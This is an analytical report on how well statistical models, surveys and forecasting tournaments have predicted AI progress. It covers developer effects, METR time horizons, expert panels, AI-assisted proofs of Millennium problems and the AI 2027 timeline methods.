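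The spread is even wider for narrower skills. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by a factor of 186. Mertens and colleagues think some developers may have focused on mathematics.

Developers also matter more for small, cheap models. The computing power that a major developer needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress. Forecasters therefore have more reason to study individual companies if they want to predict when a model of a given quality will be cheap to run than if they want to predict the next record score.

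The estimated developer effects are very imprecise for the best-known companies. The estimate for OpenAI corresponds to an advantage of about ten times over small developers, but its standard error implies a 95% range from a fifth to about 550 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. The data include only a few models from each of these companies, all of them large, so the regression can't easily separate a company's effect from that of its models' scale.

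When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the major developers' larger models, the developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differed by no more than about five percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. Meta's models scored 14 to 19 points lower than theirs for the same computing power and period. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that an aggregate forecast might have worked for any of the three leaders and been much too high for Meta.

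### What the regression leaves open

The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues also left out the ten reasoning models they had because they couldn't measure the computing power used while answering. When they put those ten back in, computing power for training explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Their estimate of 80% to 90% for the frontier therefore describes an earlier method of improving models, and the true figure for late 2026 could be lower.

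They also had to rely on a website's estimates of the size of many proprietary models. Their main results held when they removed all the models with such estimates, but this removed large proprietary models, so the check is only weak evidence that the figures for OpenAI or Anthropic are right. Each developer effect is also fixed for the whole period. If a company hired a better team halfway through, the equation would count the improvement as a run of good model effects, so some of what it assigns to individual models may come from changes in the company.

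The larger difficulty is that companies choose how much computing power to buy. The large scale of GPT-4.5's training enters the equation as computing power, although OpenAI's managers chose it. A forecaster can use the regression to predict the score from a given amount of computing power, but not to predict whether a chief executive will pay for it. The frontier trend would slow if several of the largest buyers cut their budgets together. Mertens and colleagues themselves doubt that computing power can keep growing at its past rate.

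Buying computing power doesn't guarantee a capable model, as Meta found with Behemoth. To predict a single company's results, a forecaster therefore has to estimate separately how much it will spend and how well it will use what it buys. An aggregate forecast averages both across the industry, which obscures the differences between companies.

### Models with a term for each family

A compromise is to use a common trend and add a term for each group of related models. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, did this for model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Their method first predicts a few underlying skills, such as reasoning or following instructions, and then converts the skills into benchmark scores. For each skill:

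skill = family effect + b₁ log(size) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

Size is the number of parameters. The family effect covers everything specific to the family, including the quality of its data and its training after the main run. The b terms are the same for all families, so a forecaster needs only one model from a new family to estimate how far that family lies above or below the trend. Estimating a separate slope as well would require at least two models of different sizes, and the company may have released only one.

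In the main test, Polo and colleagues included only the smallest model of a family when fitting their method, then used it to predict the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Its average error was often lower than those of the alternatives, including a statistical model that left out families and predicted scores from computing power alone. On some benchmarks, though, a version with a single common term in place of the family effects did about as well. When they extended the method to AgentBench, a test of AI agents, they had to drop the family effects because there were too few data to estimate them without fitting noise.

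In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) developed this into a form of partial pooling. They treat the family effects as draws from a common normal distribution, so the estimate for a family with few scores stays close to the average. They fitted the model to 285 language models in 170 families and gave 95% ranges for the scores of larger models they had held back, such as Llama 3 70B. Nearly all the ranges contained the actual score, so the stated uncertainty was about right.

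Most of the ranges were narrow, but they were wide for two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of reasoning puzzles set in stories. Cai and colleagues found that the width came mainly from scatter in individual scores and much less from uncertainty about the estimates. More data on the same families would therefore narrow the ranges only a little. This is consistent with the large differences that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same company.

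Some skills also depend less on scale than others. Cai and colleagues estimated that, with more training text, mathematical skill rose more than twice as fast as instruction following. Developers often teach a model to follow instructions in a later stage of training, and Polo and colleagues found that this stage improved the skill far more than extra size or text did. A forecaster who knows only how large a model will be can therefore predict its mathematical skill better than its ability to keep to a word limit.

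These methods need a score from at least one model in the family, and the size and training data of the model being predicted. They suit open models, whose developers often publish these details. Outsiders usually know neither the size nor the training data of a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the methods predicts when a company will release the model.

### METR's time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project's model starts from METR's time-horizon trend, which has no term for the developer. METR finds each agent's 50% horizon by fitting a curve that relates its success rate to the time human experts need for the tasks. It then fits a line through the logarithms of the best models' horizons over time.

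*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the seven-month doubling time and already found signs of faster growth in 2024. METR re-estimated the trend in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day estimate is based on few models.

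METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

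Growth is still exponential, but faster than the 2019 to 2025 trend implied. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the long-run trend's prediction for the end of 2026 at somewhat under 20 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon had reached about twice that prediction by November, which puts the old trend at least one doubling, or seven months, behind. A forecaster who extrapolated the long-run trend in 2025 would have been too cautious about every company at the frontier. Fitting the trend to a shorter period would have corrected the error without details about any particular company.

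It is harder to say how sharply the trend bent, because the measurements are noisy. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the recent trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added much longer tasks and still showed fast growth, so the acceleration is less likely to have been purely an artefact.

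The noise also hides differences between developers. METR's original estimates for four models added to the series between April and August 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 109 for xAI's Grok 4, 114 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 138 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A seven-month doubling time would produce about the same increase, from 94 to 138 minutes, over four months, so the trend can account for all of it. But the upper end of each model's range was roughly four times the lower end, so one company could have been well ahead of another without METR being able to tell.

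Benchmark tasks also differ from a company's own work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually check the results, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are much shorter than the trend suggests. The length of tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. If the same is true at other companies, the trend will be a poor guide to how much a particular firm gains from AI, even while it remains accurate for the benchmark.

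### When one developer leaves the trend

The best evidence on a single frontier company comes from a study by METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers were included, scores had grown 1.4 times as fast.

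METR estimated that Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of past progress in one year, while a forecaster who applied the industry's figure would have expected 1.4. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, so the gap may not be real. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

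The acceleration also seems to have a different cause from the one the regression by Mertens and colleagues would suggest. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power for training, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, how well a company uses AI internally could become a larger developer effect than any in the 2022 to 2025 data, at least until its competitors do the same.

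An outsider would have had trouble seeing this in time. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models show that the faster growth continued. Even METR could publish only part of what it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

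## Scored surveys and forecasting tournaments

Human forecasters, unlike statistical models, can consider a rumour about OpenAI's next release or a promise from a chief executive. Their scores in surveys and tournaments therefore give some idea of how well people judge the general pace of AI, and whether knowing about particular companies helps them.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

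| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When these forecasts are scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts have 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

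The four misses in the same direction are not independent pieces of evidence, because all four outcomes depended on the same general improvement in language models. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal that of the least likely outcome, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group is somewhere in between. The tournament is therefore good evidence that superforecasters expected too little of AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

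The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts' better result on AI may therefore be partly due to a general expectation of change, as well as their knowledge of the subject.

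Superforecasters were also too cautious in an earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI progress the most. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

None of these errors can easily be blamed on leaving out a particular person or company. Any developer could have reached the benchmark scores, and more than one model performed at gold-medal standard in the 2025 Olympiad. A forecaster in 2022 needed a better estimate of how fast the whole field would move, and knowing which laboratory would lead three years later would have helped little.

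### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group's members could beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

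The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does very well on such questions, while a person who gives every dramatic event a modest probability loses a little accuracy each time one doesn't happen.

This result doesn't show that trends are enough for forecasting AI, because it combines questions about AI with questions about other subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the no-change rule gets a Brier score of 0.01 on 34 questions about stable matters and 1, the worst possible score, on four questions about AI. Its average is 0.11. A forecaster who scores 0.08 on the stable questions and 0.60 on the AI questions averages 0.13, which is worse overall even though the forecaster did much better on AI.

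Forecasters who extend a trend also have to decide how far back to start it, as with METR's time horizons. For a yes-or-no event such as an Olympiad medal, there may be no series of past scores to extend.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so we can't use the scores to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

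### The survey about 2025

The website AI Digest's survey of 421 people about 2025 had a much shorter horizon and more enthusiastic participants. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
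| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

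The respondents forecast benchmark results well. They were about as accurate on SWE-Bench as the statistical forecast published in February 2025, and far more accurate on RE-Bench. People who expected AI to outperform all human workers by 2030 forecast a single year about as accurately as those who expected it later.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the news replaced a large underestimate with a smaller overestimate. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. OpenAI measured o3 at 24%, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, never measured it at more than about 19%.

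The benchmark results also depended on who ran the tests. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would have made the median forecast look less accurate, but nobody had published scores for them.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, the largest error in proportion to the result apart from the one on public concern. The question was about annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast the total for the year by mistake, but of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

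The starting value was a bigger problem. The survey's $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the value respondents saw. The same growth from the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. In proportional terms, the outdated figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half the error.

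The question combined three companies, but OpenAI earned more than four fifths of the total at the start. This made the question closer to one about a single company than one about an industry, and differences between the companies had little chance to cancel out. Someone who knew OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales well could have improved on the median forecast, at least by correcting the starting value. But Epoch AI doesn't divide the unexpected growth between the companies, so it is unclear whether respondents misjudged one of them or demand for AI in general.

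The respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern. Some expected job losses or safety worries to make technology a major political issue, and most seem to have chosen a round number such as 1% or 2%. The error was not due to any particular company or politician.

### What respondents assumed about the companies

Forecasts for Cybench were low partly because of a belief that laboratories would hide high scores. In the explanations that a few dozen people wrote, Epoch AI also found that some had made a simpler mistake, calling the benchmark difficult without extending its past trend. The statistical forecast used no theory about what companies would disclose and was almost as far off, so most of the error would probably have remained even if the respondents had judged the laboratories correctly.

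Forecasters were right about how companies would treat SWE-Bench but still predicted the scores incorrectly. Several argued that scores would rise quickly because developers trained their models to do well on it, and Anthropic often put it first when announcing a new model. Epoch AI agrees with this reasoning but can't fully explain why the best score stopped at 81%. It doubts that faulty problems set the limit, since probably only 5% to 10% are faulty, and models have between them solved 87% of the problems at least once.

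Four more questions depended directly on OpenAI, which rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
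| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer: OpenAI removed the category |

Forecasts on the three questions with known answers have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill. A rating is a company's decision as well as a measure of what its model can do, so a forecaster has to predict both. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to raise its ratings, which Epoch AI considers a small part of the error on weapons. Their larger mistake was underestimating how much AI could help people with only basic training.

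OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so even a perfect forecast of how persuasive its models would become couldn't have answered the survey's question about the persuasion rating. Someone who knew the company well might have foreseen the change, but respondents could only give a probability that the rating would rise. Question writers could avoid this problem by adding "the company drops the category" as a possible outcome, or by choosing a measure the company doesn't control.

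### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the *Biological Anchors* report, came third in the 2025 survey. When she reviewed her answers, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 sharply raised the top score about a week after she registered her forecasts. She predicted revenue of $17 billion, which was almost as far off as the median respondent's forecast. She had also misread the question as being about the full year's revenue, but she thinks this made no difference because she multiplied the survey's outdated starting value by the growth she expected.

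For 2026 she gave ranges as well as medians. She expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach $110 billion in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

Cotra revised her time-horizon forecast in less than two months. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that 24 hours was much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If the working week in METR's November update means 40 hours, her original median was too low, but the result was near the top of her original range, and her revised guess now looks too high. As with o3 and FrontierMath, one company's striking result seems to have led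 to an overcorrection.

She also made ten predictions about practical tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence reported how they stood:

- **Mathematics:** several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI had also produced results that might merit a leading journal, though perhaps not papers written well enough to appear in one.
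- **Games:** Claude had finished two Pokémon games, but AI was far from matching a top player at the strategy game *Slay the Spire 2*.
- **Game design:** AI had probably made a simple visual novel that met her lower standard, but nothing close to the higher one.
- **Video:** a coherent four-minute film seemed within reach by the end of the year.
- **Logistics:** it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it clearly could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests.

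Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This is a rough estimate made with the help of two AI models, and she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. She was most clearly too cautious in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check an answer, and about right on tasks that require dealing with venues, caterers and guests. None of the ten milestones depended on a particular company, since any developer's system would count.

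### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but a few short-term ones already have informative results.

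In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the forecast for 2030.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved all three. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so one unusually favourable set can permanently raise the answer. Even so, an expert who did not expect 33% until 2030 was almost certainly too cautious.

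A second early miss concerns the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both medians are very likely too low, because even at the old seven-month doubling time, the record would grow to about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

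One model from one company had therefore provided nearly all the growth that the forecasters expected over eight months. Knowing how strong Mythos was would have given a forecaster a great advantage in April, but mainly because the question covered a short period. Over a few years, early knowledge of one release matters less, because other developers can reach the same level.

The superforecasters have been revising their views faster than the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, where 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. The superforecasters' median date for AGI is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters' excessive caution in 2022 may not be a lasting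 trait.

### How forecasters used a chief executive's promise

A LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems gives the best view of how forecasters handle information about a particular company. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Panel members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter giving 81% or more.

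Much of the disagreement was about whether to believe Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The press later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited his statement as strong evidence. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity, and pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years.

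Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. He gave 2% for 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before recognising it.

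Mayland handled companies differently in a forecast about driverless taxis. He started with Waymo's 0.27% share of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024 and assumed it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He kept this trend as his central forecast but considered two ways it might be wrong: Elon Musk might suddenly turn existing Teslas into driverless taxis, or an accident might provoke regulators. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland suspected that the experts had paid too little attention to how hard it is to expand city by city and get regulatory approval.

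### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems within 15 months of the LEAP survey.

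Hassabis was right about the problem and only a few months too early about the date, but another company solved it first. His statement was better evidence of what the leading laboratories could soon do than of what his own would achieve. Mayland was right to give it weight, and forecasters who discounted it as publicity ignored useful information about the whole field.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus crowd's forecast date for a proof was around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts regularly, so they probably expected a proof somewhat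 sooner than that.

Specialist knowledge did not prevent forecasting errors. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 about five weeks before the proof. By then OpenAI had already provided a strong hint by announcing, on 6 October, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full one. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime and found the full proof far more shocking.

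A few people predicted it. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that there would be a proof by the end of 2026, and won $200. But with so many people making predictions about AI, some would be right by chance.

The exact date depended on one person and one company. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early approach, and the model he used was not public, so outsiders could not have tested it. But Alpöge doesn't explain the wider surprise that AI could solve problems of this kind in 2026, because OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes two months earlier. Forecasters had underestimated how soon the first of several capable groups would succeed.

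One event is also not enough to show that LEAP's forecast was wrong. Things with a 20% chance happen one time in five, and 60% by 2040 leans towards the right answer. If the question resolves as "yes" by 2030, the median expert will have a Brier score of 0.64 for that date and Mayland will have 0.36. The event does add to the evidence from the 2022 tournament and LiveCodeBench Pro that expert panels have been too cautious about AI in mathematics and programming.

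The official answer may still depend on the Clay Institute. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP requires a credible report from the institute that someone has found a solution, and if humans were involved, three of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the work probably needed AI. Both solutions date from autumn 2026, so under the two-year rule the institute can't award a prize before autumn 2028, although it might acknowledge a solution sooner. Mayland's 2% for 2027 may therefore score very well even though AI has already done the mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says that its rules come from a "pre-AI era" and that it has not decided what to do.

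A stricter Metaculus question (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2035. Alpöge's proof would not count because he worked on it with Claude, so a forecaster could have failed to predict the 2026 breakthrough and still turn out to be right on this question.

Before the Riemann proof, a prediction market gave a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within a week of the proof, the probability was above 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

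### Bias, overconfidence and the role of particular actors

The clearest bias is that expert panels and superforecasters have predicted too little progress on AI benchmarks and in mathematics. However, respondents to the 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks, and Cotra was slightly too optimistic that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions about that year, found that most had overestimated AI's capabilities. Its sample is skewed, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, adding the same correction to every AI forecast would make some of them worse.

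In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) analyzed a survey in which he had invited his readers to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the truth. He found that respondents were overconfident throughout the survey. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, for example, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half the respondents must therefore be wrong, when only a tenth should be. Carlini had no results to compare with the ranges, so his analysis can't show whether the respondents expected too much or too little.

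Respondents to the 2025 survey gave better ranges than Carlini's readers, at least for benchmarks, possibly because the horizon was shorter. About a third of respondents gave valid 80% ranges. Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 80% of these ranges contained the result, although only 70% did for Cybench. For revenue, 58% did. The revenue forecasts were both too low and too certain, and wider ranges would have helped even without better information about OpenAI.

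LEAP's experts also disagree more than their individual ranges suggest. Murphy and colleagues estimate that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. A typical expert's forecast therefore has a standard deviation about 70% as large as the whole panel's. Someone who relies on a single expert's range will usually be too confident, unless there is good reason to think that this expert knows more than the others.

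Few of the errors can be traced to a particular actor. The clearest case is the persuasion question, which became unanswerable when OpenAI removed that category from its own risk framework. Beliefs about secretive laboratories probably explain a few points of the error on Cybench. The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic explains part of the error on revenue, but an outdated starting value contributed about as much. The forecasts for Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems were low mainly because forecasters underestimated the pace of the whole field, since any of several laboratories could settle those questions.

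## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Few forecasters publish enough detail for a reader to trace an error to its source, but the AI Futures Project does. It publishes its model, the model's input values and its reasons for each revision, and it has graded its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, against actual events.

The project released *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The title may suggest more confidence in 2027 than the team had. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year in his forecast. His median was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. A forecaster who thinks long delays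 are possible will usually have a median later than the mode.

### Dating Automated Coder from time horizons

The project's main milestone for programming is now Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. *AI 2027* used a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. To estimate when AI will reach either milestone using METR's time horizons, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and a guess at the horizon an AI would need to do the whole job.

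In April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered his threshold from three years of work, or about 6,000 hours, to one year. Under the old values, the time horizon would reach the threshold after 12 doublings, or 66 months, in autumn 2031. Under the new values, it would take 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months, and reach the threshold in autumn 2029.

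His published median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than the date from this simple calculation. The full model also allows for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and for AI speeding up AI research.

In June 2025, a blogger known as titotal published the most detailed critique of the forecast. One of its main targets was superexponential growth. In one version of the original model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, an unlimited number of doublings takes 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal argued that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the result, that measured AI performance had little influence on it, and that the authors had not justified the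 shape.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations. They promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. But they rejected titotal's larger conclusions. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that the model had been good enough to publish.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A "serious possibility" needs only a moderate probability, which a rough model can support, while titotal's criticism applies mainly to using the model to predict a particular date. The forecasters have since moved closer to titotal on the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" of dating Automated Coder from time horizons. The first is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one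 does. The second is that people disagree so much about superexponential growth that their forecasts can differ enormously.

### Dating it from uplift and revenue

The August update added two more methods. The authors' favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

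months remaining = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one of his values.

| Value changed | Months remaining | Date of Automated Coder |
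|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold, a major problem with time horizons, matters little here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters far more, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April.

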